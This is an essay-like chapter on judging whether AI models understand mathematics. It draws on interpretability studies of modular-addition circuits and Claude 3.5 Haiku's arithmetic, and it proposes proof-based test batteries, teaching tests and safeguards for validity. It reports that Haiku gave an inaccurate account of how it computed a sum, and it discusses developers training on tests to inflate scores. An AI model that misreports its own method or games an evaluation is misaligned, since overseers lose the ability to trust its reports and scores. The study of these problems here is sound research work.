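Exposition improved less than one might expect from the correctness scores. ProofCouncil received full marks for exposition on four solutions, but First Proof (2026) reports that a third of its solutions had negative average scores and describes the exposition of AI proofs as generally weak. Bad writing alone doesn't show that a system lacks understanding. Thurston's papers on foliations were difficult to read, but he understood the subject. The referees also couldn't ask a system to expand a thin step or say which step was hardest. A research-level version of PRIM could use the contributors' statements of their main ideas as human-written reference ideas, but it would need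 new problems because First Proof has published these statements.

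## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can study a model's answers, but they can also study the computations inside the neural network that produce them, which is called interpretability research. Addition modulo 113 is a simple example of why this might matter for understanding.

Adding two numbers modulo 113 means adding them as usual and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, so the answer is 13. With numbers from 0 to 112 there are only 113² = 12,769 possible sums, so a small table could hold every answer. A system that worked out each sum would give the same answers as the table, and no test made up of these sums could tell the two apart. Avigad ignores what a system is made of but would still distinguish them by how their answers depend on one another, which someone can find out only by looking inside.

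The mechanism also matters in practice because no test can cover the endless possible questions in most of mathematics. If two models have equal scores but only one uses the structure of the problems, knowing how each works gives a reason to expect different results on a new kind of problem. More testing could also reveal the difference, but only if the testers thought of the right problems.

### Adding on a circle

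Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network on 30% of the 12,769 sums. It was a one-layer transformer, a much smaller version of the networks behind language models. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 56 comes after 55. The network nevertheless learned to add numbers as rotations around a circle:

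1. It turns each number a into the angle 2πka/113, where k is a fixed whole number called the frequency, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines the angles x and y of the two numbers, using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 if c is correct and less than 1 otherwise.
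4. It does this for five frequencies, adds up the scores and picks the answer with the highest total.

The network never has to compute a remainder, because 126 steps around a circle of 113 end in the same place as 13 steps. The identities in step 2 have the same form as ac − bd and ad + bc in the theorem about sums of two squares, because multiplying two complex numbers adds their angles.

The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It needs several because one frequency leaves near ties. For 55 + 71, frequency 14 gives the correct answer, 13, a score of 1 and the wrong answer 21 a score of 0.998. The two answers are 8 steps apart, and 14 × 8 = 112, which is almost a full turn of 113. If all five frequencies count equally, 13 gets a total of 5 and 21 gets about 1.4.

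Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account in several ways. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the network's error, on the measure used to train it, while removing everything else reduced that error by 70%. Removing a frequency lowers the correct answer's score for every sum, so the network differs from a table in the way that matters for Avigad.

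During its first 1,400 passes through the training sums, the network memorized their answers but did badly on the other 70% of sums. The circular method then formed gradually over about 8,000 more passes, but results on new sums stayed poor because the memorized answers still interfered. Training also penalized large weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and this penalty eventually removed the memorized answers. Accuracy on new sums then rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking". A test on new sums halfway through would have suggested that the network had learned nothing general, although much of the circular method had already formed.

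The method also appears outside transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that had learned to do modular addition with pictures.

### Similar networks, different methods

Networks that learn the same sums can learn different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar networks on addition modulo 59. One, a standard transformer, used the method above, which they call the Clock. The other had a fixed setting for attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much each symbol influences the others. It used a different method, the Pizza.

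The Pizza network also places numbers on a circle, but then finds the point midway between the two it has to add. On a clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 10 + 6 all come to 4 o'clock, and the midpoints of these pairs all lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible sum has its own line through the center, so the network can work out the sum from the line. This fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10.

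Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the Pizza network is more likely to get nearly opposite pairs wrong. It compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues restricted each network to its three main circles, the Clock network still got every sum right and the Pizza network got 91.4% right. A tester who knew only that both networks normally add well would have no reason to check nearly opposite pairs.

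*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two methods are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from several remainders. For example, 23 is the only number below 105 that leaves remainders 2, 3 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7. Similarly, each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and together they leave only one.

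Both descriptions can be right. The abstract one captures what the networks have in common, while the detailed one lets us predict where the Pizza network will fail. So whether two systems add "in the same way" depends on how much detail we need. The same will be true when we ask whether a model proves a theorem the way a mathematician would.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Language models learn arithmetic from their training text. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 6.

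To add 36 and 59, the model used two pathways in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". The other computed the last digit, using a stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the correct answer.

The stored fact was also active in text with no obvious connection to addition. In one example, the model had to predict the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the model had learned something more general than the answers to sums written with a plus sign.

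Other researchers have found similar combinations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) cites work by Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) and by Nikankin and colleagues (2025). Across these and related studies, models worked out in parallel whether a sum was even, what its last digit was and roughly how large it was. Finding the last digit is addition modulo 10, so language models do some of the same kind of arithmetic as the small network.

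A method like this may not extend to longer numbers as easily as carrying does. If the model has only an estimate and the last digit, the estimate has to be within 5 of the true sum, which is much harder for numbers in the millions. A model that writes out its steps can avoid the problem by using another method.

### The model's account of its method

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. But when they traced the sum again in this exchange, they found the same parallel pathways as before. They attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition by different processes. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, and nothing required its explanations to match its calculations.

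People also misreport how they calculate. Someone who remembers that 7 × 8 = 56 may say that they added 7 to 49, and we wouldn't conclude that they don't understand multiplication. Haiku's misreport is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't understand addition, but much better evidence that a model's description of its method can't replace examining the method.

Haiku's answer misdescribed what it had done, but it gave a correct argument that the sum is 95. Mathematicians often value such arguments more than accurate reports of how a result was found. A published proof usually leaves out how its author found it, and readers don't take this as a sign that the author doesn't understand the theorem.

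An adult who wrongly claims to have carried the 1 has almost certainly used that method before and could use it again, whereas Haiku might only be able to describe it. A tester could check by asking for a sum in base 8, where carrying works the same way but the familiar answers are wrong. In base 8, 36 + 57 = 115, because 6 + 7 is one eight and five ones. PRIM's results raise a similar question about whether a model that can name the key idea of a proof can also use it.

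### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that language models have some forms of understanding. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three tiers by what a network connects.

| Tier | What the network has | Main example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conceptual | A feature that unites different appearances of the same thing | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet |
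| State of the world | Links between features that match the facts, sometimes updated as the facts change | A network that keeps track of the board in the game Othello |
| Principled | A compact circuit that takes the place of many memorized facts | The network that adds modulo 113 |

The bridge feature responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures. When researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The Othello network was trained only on lists of moves, without the rules or any depiction of a board. Researchers could still read the state of every square from its internal activity, and when they changed that activity to represent a different board, the network chose moves that were legal only on that board.

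A reviewer of the paper objected that a network may contain information without understanding it. Someone could work out the position of the jet stream from the numbers in a climate model, but the model doesn't understand jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the Othello network stores the board in a simple form and uses it to choose moves. This shows that the network represents the board, but as Gupta and Pruthi argue, keeping track of a situation isn't enough to understand mathematics.

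The principled tier is therefore the most important for mathematics. Beckmann and Queloz hold that the modular addition circuit meets the main conditions philosophers have proposed for explanatory understanding. It relies on facts about angles, unifies thousands of sums in the way Kitcher values, and gives correct answers to new sums.

A pocket calculator meets much the same conditions, yet few people would say that it understands addition. It uses a compact, correct method that works for sums nobody has tried before. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that engineers gave the calculator its method, while the network discovered one that replaced its memorized answers. But if someone copied the trained network's weights to a new machine, the copy would have discovered nothing, and it would be odd to say that only the original understood.

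A better reply is that the circuit is one part of understanding. The network that adds modulo 113 can't add modulo 114, explain why its method works or recognize when to use it. Beckmann and Queloz partly allow for this by calling its understanding "crystallized", meaning fixed during training, as opposed to the "fluid" ability to find a new principle when a problem requires one. On the ability view, the circuit would explain how the network has one narrow ability. Someone persuaded by Searle's Chinese room would not accept even that much as understanding, since a circuit only follows rules.

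### A good circuit among many shortcuts

Beckmann and Queloz themselves raise the further problem that a language model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorized text and crude shortcuts to general circuits, which often work on the same problem at once. In one case they discuss, researchers found a circuit that correctly handled the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that responded to the argument's subject matter could overwhelm that circuit. The model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were implausible.

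People have the same bias and use plenty of shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz think the difference is that people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that cover many cases. Whether or not current models can do this, finding a good circuit in a model doesn't show that the circuit determines the model's answers. To test that, researchers have to interfere with the circuit and see what changes, as Nanda and colleagues did when they removed frequencies.

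Merullo and colleagues, whose study Beckmann and Queloz also describe, tried to separate memorization from more general mechanisms across a whole model. They removed the weights that matter for only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text from memory and at answering factual questions without a source, but largely kept its ability to reason logically. If this worked for mathematics, a tester could remove much of what a model has memorized and see which proofs it can still produce. That would be useful evidence when the training data is secret.

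### From sums to proofs

Sums and board positions are much simpler than proofs. To show that a model understands a proof in Hamami and Morris's sense, researchers would have to find something like a plan inside the model and show that the plan affects what the model writes.

Lindsey and colleagues found a simple case of planning in poetry. They gave the language model Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for possible final words such as "rabbit" were already active, and changing those features changed how the line ended. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or their method may miss some plans.

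Researchers have shown that a model's intermediate conclusion can affect its answer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered Sacramento.

The same technique could in principle test whether a model uses the idea behind a proof. As a model writes the argument about sums of two squares, researchers could replace its internal representation of i with one for √−2. If the model is using the idea, the rest of the proof should change and end with numbers of the form a² + 2b². A model reproducing a memorized proof might still reach the usual conclusion.

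### What researchers can't yet see

An experiment like this would be difficult with the methods Lindsey and colleagues used. They got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also studied a simplified replacement for the model, so they had to check their conclusions by intervening in the original. Each of their diagrams explains a single piece of output, usually one word, while a research proof may depend on weeks of work by many copies of a model.

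Anthropic has since moved away from trying to explain its models completely. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Both teams still look inside models, but a full account of how a model proves theorems is no longer their main goal.

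One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. This also matters for mathematics. As models improve at this, their written work will show less of how they reach their answers, so evidence from inside the model will matter more to testers.

Some researchers are more optimistic about complete explanations. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues for the working hypothesis that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Many researchers had thought that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which would make single neurons nearly impossible to interpret. Cammarata attributes the best-known examples of such neurons mostly to flaws in early networks and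 weak tools. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will respond.

Even if this is right, describing every neuron would not by itself explain how a model found a proof, just as a reader can check every line of a proof without seeing its plan. In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) praises the work and expects at least some of it to carry over to other models, but points out that nobody outside the leading AI companies knows whether it applies to those companies' models, whose designs are secret. Those models produced most of the famous proofs of 2026.

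## Designing an evaluation of mathematical understanding

Researchers can't yet trace how a large model finds a proof, so an evaluation has to rely mainly on what the model does. Its designers need to show that it has construct validity, meaning that it measures what they claim it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles presenting benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. When articles defined what they were measuring, 47.8% of the definitions were contested. People also disagree about what understanding is, so evaluators should say which view of it they are testing.

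### What a score can show

In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements. EQUATION calculates the distance as ½gt², which ignores air resistance. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. LOOK-UP therefore understands falling objects better if understanding is just success on this test, but if understanding is a grasp of how distance depends on time, EQUATION understands them better and the scores are misleading.

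A defender of the ability view can also prefer EQUATION, because LOOK-UP fails on any time that isn't in its table. But Chen and colleagues conclude that performance can constitute understanding only on an ability view. On other views, performance is at best indirect evidence of understanding.

| View | What it predicts about a system that understands | Test that bears on it | What could produce a pass without understanding |
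| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp of an explanation | It can say why the theorem holds and which details are incidental | Ask for the reason, then ask about a coincidence that has none | A memorized explanation |
| Abilities | It can adapt the proof, find errors and reject false variants, without a huge search | Vary the problem, and limit attempts and computing time | Training on similar variations, or questions that are too narrow |
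| Conscious insight | It experiences seeing why the theorem holds | No accepted test | Imitation of what people say about insight |
| Community | People can learn the mathematics from its work and use it | Teach readers, then give them new problems | Readers who already knew the idea or worked it out themselves |

The community row covers tests of people's understanding, not the system's. Chen and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted way to measure subjective experience, so evaluators should say that they haven't tested for conscious insight. Penrose's version of the conscious-insight view is an exception, because he expects a machine without consciousness to fail somewhere, and a test can look for that failure.

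Evaluators also have to specify which system they are testing. A model working alone, a model with Lean and a search engine, and a model guided by a mathematician may get very different results. Chen and colleagues point out that in the last case, the understanding may belong to the model and the mathematician together, not to either alone.

### A battery on sums of two squares

A convenient example is the theorem that the product of two sums of two squares is a sum of two squares. A tester could set four tasks about it, each in a fresh conversation so that one task doesn't give away the answer to another.

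The first task is to explain why the theorem holds. A good answer gives the argument through norms, not just the algebra in which the terms in 2abcd cancel. The tester can then ask for two ways to write 221, which is 13 × 17, as a sum of two squares. A model that can use the explanation will multiply 3 + 2i by 4 + i to get 10 + 11i, then by 4 − i to get 14 + 5i. So 221 is both 10² + 11² and 14² + 5².

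Next, the tester asks for the same result for numbers of the form a² + 2b². Replacing i with √−2 gives

(a² + 2b²)(c² + 2d²) = (ac − 2bd)² + 2(ad + bc)²

A model that has only partly memorized the original formula might write ac − bd instead of ac − 2bd. A numerical check exposes the error. Since 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², the formula should give 3 × 11 = 33. The correct version gives 1² + 2 × 4² = 33, but the faulty one gives 2² + 2 × 4² = 36.

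In the third task, the tester asks whether the theorem also holds for sums of three squares. It doesn't, and a model can show this with 3 × 5 = 15. The only squares up to 15 are 0, 1, 4 and 9, and no three of them add up to 15, even with repeats.

The last task is to find a planted error. Changing a sign in the algebra would be too easy, because a model could find the mistake by multiplying out. The following "proof" of the false theorem about three squares is a better test:

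1. Consider numbers of the form a + bi + cj, where i² = j² = −1 and ij = ji = 0.
2. Let α* be α with the signs of i and j reversed, and let N(α) = αα*. Then N(α) = a² + b² + c².
3. Reversing the signs respects multiplication, so (αβ)* = α*β*.
4. Therefore N(αβ) = (αβ)(α*β*) = (αα*)(ββ*) = N(α)N(β), and a product of two sums of three squares is a sum of three squares.

The first three steps are correct. The fourth regroups the factors, which is not allowed in this number system, because (ii)j = −j but i(ij) = 0. For α = 1 + i + j and β = 2 + i, the norms are 3 and 5, but αβ is 1 + 3i + 2j, whose norm is 14, not 15. Every line resembles the genuine proof, so a model that has only memorized that proof may accept this one. A model that knows what the proof relies on should notice that regrouping is valid for products of Gaussian integers but not for products of these numbers. Avigad counts rejecting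 illegitimate inferences as part of understanding Euclidean geometry, and the same should hold here. The tester should also mix in sound proofs.

The norm proof makes the first two tasks easy and shows where to look in the last. It helps less with three squares, because the lack of an obvious norm doesn't prove that the theorem fails. A counterexample does, and someone who has never heard of Gaussian integers can find one with a short search. A correct answer about three squares is therefore weak evidence that a model grasps the idea of the proof.

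A better false variant is the claim that numbers of the form 2a² + 3b² are closed under multiplication. The number 5 has this form, since it is 2 + 3, but 25 does not. Here the idea behind the norm proof also reveals what is true instead. Since 2a² + 3b² is the product of a√2 + b√−3 and a√2 − b√−3, one can multiply two such expressions:

(a√2 + b√−3)(c√2 + d√−3) = (2ac − 3bd) + (ad + bc)√−6

So the product of two numbers of the form 2a² + 3b² always has the form x² + 6y². For example, 5 × 5 = 25 = 1² + 6 × 2². On Steiner's account, someone who understands the original theorem should be able to find the theorem that replaces a false one.

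The tester should report the four results separately. A model that gives an excellent explanation but gets the formula for a² + 2b² wrong has probably repeated the explanation from memory. One that adapts the formula but can't explain it may have found the result by trial and error.

### Replacing the famous theorem

A current model could answer most of this battery's questions from memory, because the theorem is in many textbooks and its explanation is in Avigad's chapter. A good test needs a theorem that its discoverers haven't yet published. Before any model sees it, they should write down a true variant, a false variant, a flawed proof and the reasons they would accept. First Proof's contributors already record the main ideas of their solutions in advance.

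An unpublished theorem may still have a familiar proof, so the contributors should search for the closest published argument and choose variations for which copying it gives a wrong answer. For example, (a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)², but copying ac − bd gives a wrong answer for (a² + 2b²)(c² + 2d²), where the correct term is ac − 2bd.

Testers can still use the famous version as a pilot to find unclear questions and train graders. People as well as models should take the final test. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, which discusses the study of potemkin understanding, points out that people also have a gap between stating a concept and applying it. Without human results, testers could mistake a gap that people share for one found only in models.

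### Barman and colleagues' benchmark

The most developed proposal for a general test comes from the natural sciences. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, treat understanding as an ability that comes in degrees, and propose three kinds of questions to measure it:

- **What-questions** ask for information, such as the charge of the electron.
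- **Why-questions** ask for an explanation. Some ask for a contrast, such as why one patient recovered and another didn't, and others ask why two things are alike.
- **Counterfactual questions** ask what would happen if something were different. For a weight bouncing on a spring, a tester might ask what would happen if the spring were stiffer, or if it broke.

Barman and colleagues want to combine tests from different fields into one Scientific Understanding Benchmark. Experts in each field would write the questions and keep the answers off the internet. A system's score would depend on how many questions it answered correctly, with some counting more than others.

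Their scheme applies to mathematics with one change. A counterfactual question has to alter the problem, because mathematical truths could not have been otherwise. For sums of two squares, a tester could ask what the norm of 3 + 2i is, why 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways but 13 in only one, and what happens if √−2 replaces i.

A reviewer objected that answering counterfactual questions might be sufficient for understanding, which would make the other questions unnecessary. Barman and colleagues reply that a test with only counterfactual questions would miss lesser degrees of understanding. They also assume that anyone who can answer counterfactual questions can answer why-questions. That may be true of people, but in PRIM some models solved many problems whose key ideas they couldn't name. A single total would hide this difference, and a model with an excellent memory could make up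 for failed counterfactual questions by answering what-questions. Reporting a separate score for each of the three kinds of question would avoid both problems.

A deeper criticism applies to any test based only on behavior. Barman and colleagues argue that we judge people's understanding by what they can do, for example in exams, and should judge machines the same way. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, responds to such arguments by pointing out how much else we know about people. When someone reports being in pain, we also know that they have a nervous system and a childhood in which they learned what pain is. We lack this background knowledge about machines, so he thinks no behavioral test can show that a machine understands. He wants researchers to also study how systems produce their answers.

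Konigsberg's objection is strong against giving a model a human exam and interpreting the result as one would a student's, but weaker against a test designed around the ways models fail. He supports the objection with Ned Block's version of the perfect lookup table, which nobody could build. Still, he is right that evidence about how a model works would make a high score more convincing.

Barman and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what score should count as sufficient understanding, that experts may be unavailable to check answers, and that some questions have no known answer. They suggest recording a system's answers to open questions and grading them once the correct answers are known. This suits mathematics well, because a later proof can settle whether an answer was right.

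As of November 2025, De Regt, who co-proposed the benchmark, had only begun working with colleagues on whether such a benchmark is possible, according to the notes to Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (2025). Others have since built tests from counterfactual questions. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) describes one, WhatIfBench, which has 220 open-ended questions, 113 of them about science and technology. Each question has its own grading guide and no single correct conclusion. This format suits open-ended scenarios, but variations of a theorem usually have definite answers and are easier to grade.

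### Tests by teaching

Evaluators can also judge a system's explanation by what others learn from it. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) hold that a system has gained scientific understanding if it can transfer that understanding to a human expert. In their test, a teacher, either a person or an AI system, explains a theory to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee can't tell whose explanations are better, the teacher passes.

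Barman and colleagues raise three objections to the test. First, a teacher who understands the theory may fail because the student learns badly. Second, a teacher and student who are equally wrong may pass. Third, the result may depend on the referee, because the test has no rules for which explanations to compare or how to compare them. They propose testing the student before and after the lesson, with different questions on the same material, and testing the teacher separately.

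Their version still needs a control group, since students may improve just by thinking about the problem. Suppose that students who study a model's explanation of a new theorem improve from 30% to 60%, while similar students who spend the same time with a bare proof improve from 30% to 50%. The explanation accounts for only 10 of the 30 points gained. With 50 students in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points in individual gains, the 95% confidence interval for this difference is about 2 to 18 points. A third group could study an explanation by the mathematician who proved the theorem, which would show how the model's explanation compares with a human expert's.

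The questions after the lesson should be problems that the explanation doesn't answer. For example, readers who have studied the norm proof for sums of two squares could work on 2a² + 3b². The evaluators should also let some readers question the model and give others only its written explanation, since a text can't respond to a reader's particular confusion.

Weaker models could serve as students, and Krenn and colleagues see no objection in principle to AI students. They are cheap to run, and testers can restart the same model for each explanation so that earlier lessons don't affect later ones. However, an explanation that helps a weaker model may be useless to a person. A model may also benefit from a clue to the answer without learning the idea, so results from AI students can't replace results from people.

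Nobody seems to have published a full test of this kind on a model's explanation of a research-level proof. The nearest experiment is part of the PRIM study, in which weaker models solved more problems when given GPT-5.4's key ideas. But the models used each idea on the problem it was written for, so it worked as a hint. The experiment didn't show that they had learned anything they could use on other problems.

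Xing and colleagues also trained models with key ideas as guidance, then tested them on new problems without key ideas. The models' average scores across several benchmarks rose by 2.42 to 4.48 points. This is better evidence of transfer, but the training changed the models' weights over many examples, so the result doesn't measure how much a reader would learn from one explanation.

An example from physics shows why it isn't enough to test whether the student learned. Krenn and colleagues describe an algorithm that designed quantum optics experiments and represented them as graphs. Physicists could see from the graphs why the designs worked, and applied the underlying principle elsewhere without further computation. But Krenn and colleagues doubt that the algorithm understood the principle, because it did not explain the principle in terms of quantum theory. The physicists may have supplied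 the understanding themselves, which is a reason to test the teacher as well.

### Threats to validity

Even a well-designed battery can give misleading results, most obviously because of contamination. Bean and colleagues recommend checking for it, keeping some questions private, and adding a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that developers can search for to keep the test out of their training data. These measures don't protect a question that a company has stored from an earlier test, so evaluators need an agreement about what the company may keep. They should also compare scores on private questions with scores on public ones of similar difficulty, since much higher scores on the public ones suggest that memory is helping.

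When good answers are rare, even small error rates in a model used as a grader can greatly distort scores. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 5% of bad answers and wrongly fails 5% of good ones. A model that answers 10 of 100 questions well will then score 14%, because the grader passes 9.5 of the 10 good answers and 4.5 of the 90 bad ones. Mathematicians should therefore grade a random sample without seeing the grader's verdicts, and report both error rates. They should also look for good answers that differ from the reference. When Xing and colleagues examined 100 answers that GPT-5.4 had graded as wrong, they found one with a valid alternative idea. A grader from a different company than the model under test is also safer.

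Experts may disagree about which of two explanations is better, even when they agree that both are correct. Narrower questions can reduce this disagreement. For example, two mathematicians who disagree about whether a proof "explains" a theorem may still agree about whether it shows which assumptions the theorem needs. For the remaining disagreements, several mathematicians should compare the explanations two at a time, and the evaluators should publish the spread of their judgments along with the average. The evaluators should also keep the disputed cases, because dropping them would make the test look more objective than it is.

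Training on the test is harder to prevent than contamination, because a developer can do it without seeing the questions. Bean and colleagues point out that researchers working to improve their scores on a popular benchmark choose methods that suit it. A company could generate thousands of theorems with planted errors and train a model to find them, and the model might learn what planted errors usually look like. Independent evaluators should therefore use new theorems in every round and change the tasks as well. If scores fall sharply when a familiar task takes an unfamiliar form, the earlier scores probably reflected practice with the format.

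Selective reporting can make a weak model look strong even on a perfect test. If a company compares two equally good models in 20 independent ways, there is about a 64% chance that at least one comparison will be significant at the 5% level. Evaluators can guard against this by publishing a plan in advance that fixes the model version, instructions, number of attempts and scoring rules. They should then report every run, including refusals and failures. The plan should also state what conclusion each result would support. Bean and colleagues, for example, judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but want more clarity when people take its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

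### How much a score can vary by chance

A test contains only a sample of the questions it could have asked. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding a subject as being able to answer a specified set of questions satisfactorily, and proposes testing it with questions drawn at random from that set. If a model gets a proportion p of n such questions right, the approximate 95% interval is

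p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n)

PRIM has 182 problems, so a score of 50% has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.25/182), or about 7 percentage points. Halving that margin would take four times as many problems. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because a model that fails 1.6% of all possible questions still has about a 5% chance of getting 182 random ones all right.

Two models that answer the same questions can be compared more precisely. Suppose model A solves 14 problems that model B misses, and B solves 4 that A misses. A's lead of 10 problems, or 5.5 points, is smaller than a margin of 7 points, but if the models were equally good, a split of those 18 problems at least this uneven would happen only about 3% of the time. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

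The formula applies only to independent questions, and four tasks about one theorem are not independent. Suppose a test has 180 questions, four on each of 45 theorems, and results on the same theorem have a correlation of 0.5. The test gives only as much information as 72 independent questions, and the margin of error for a score of 50% grows to about 12 points. Adding theorems therefore improves the test more than adding questions about each one, though unpublished theorems are much harder to collect.

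The formula also does not account for mistakes in the answer key. While preparing PRIM, Xing and colleagues corrected the official answers to 15 of the 182 problems. The corrections changed 11 of the strongest model's answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, raising its score by 6 points. Evaluators should therefore have mathematicians check the key before the test, and check it again wherever strong models give the same answer and it differs from the key.
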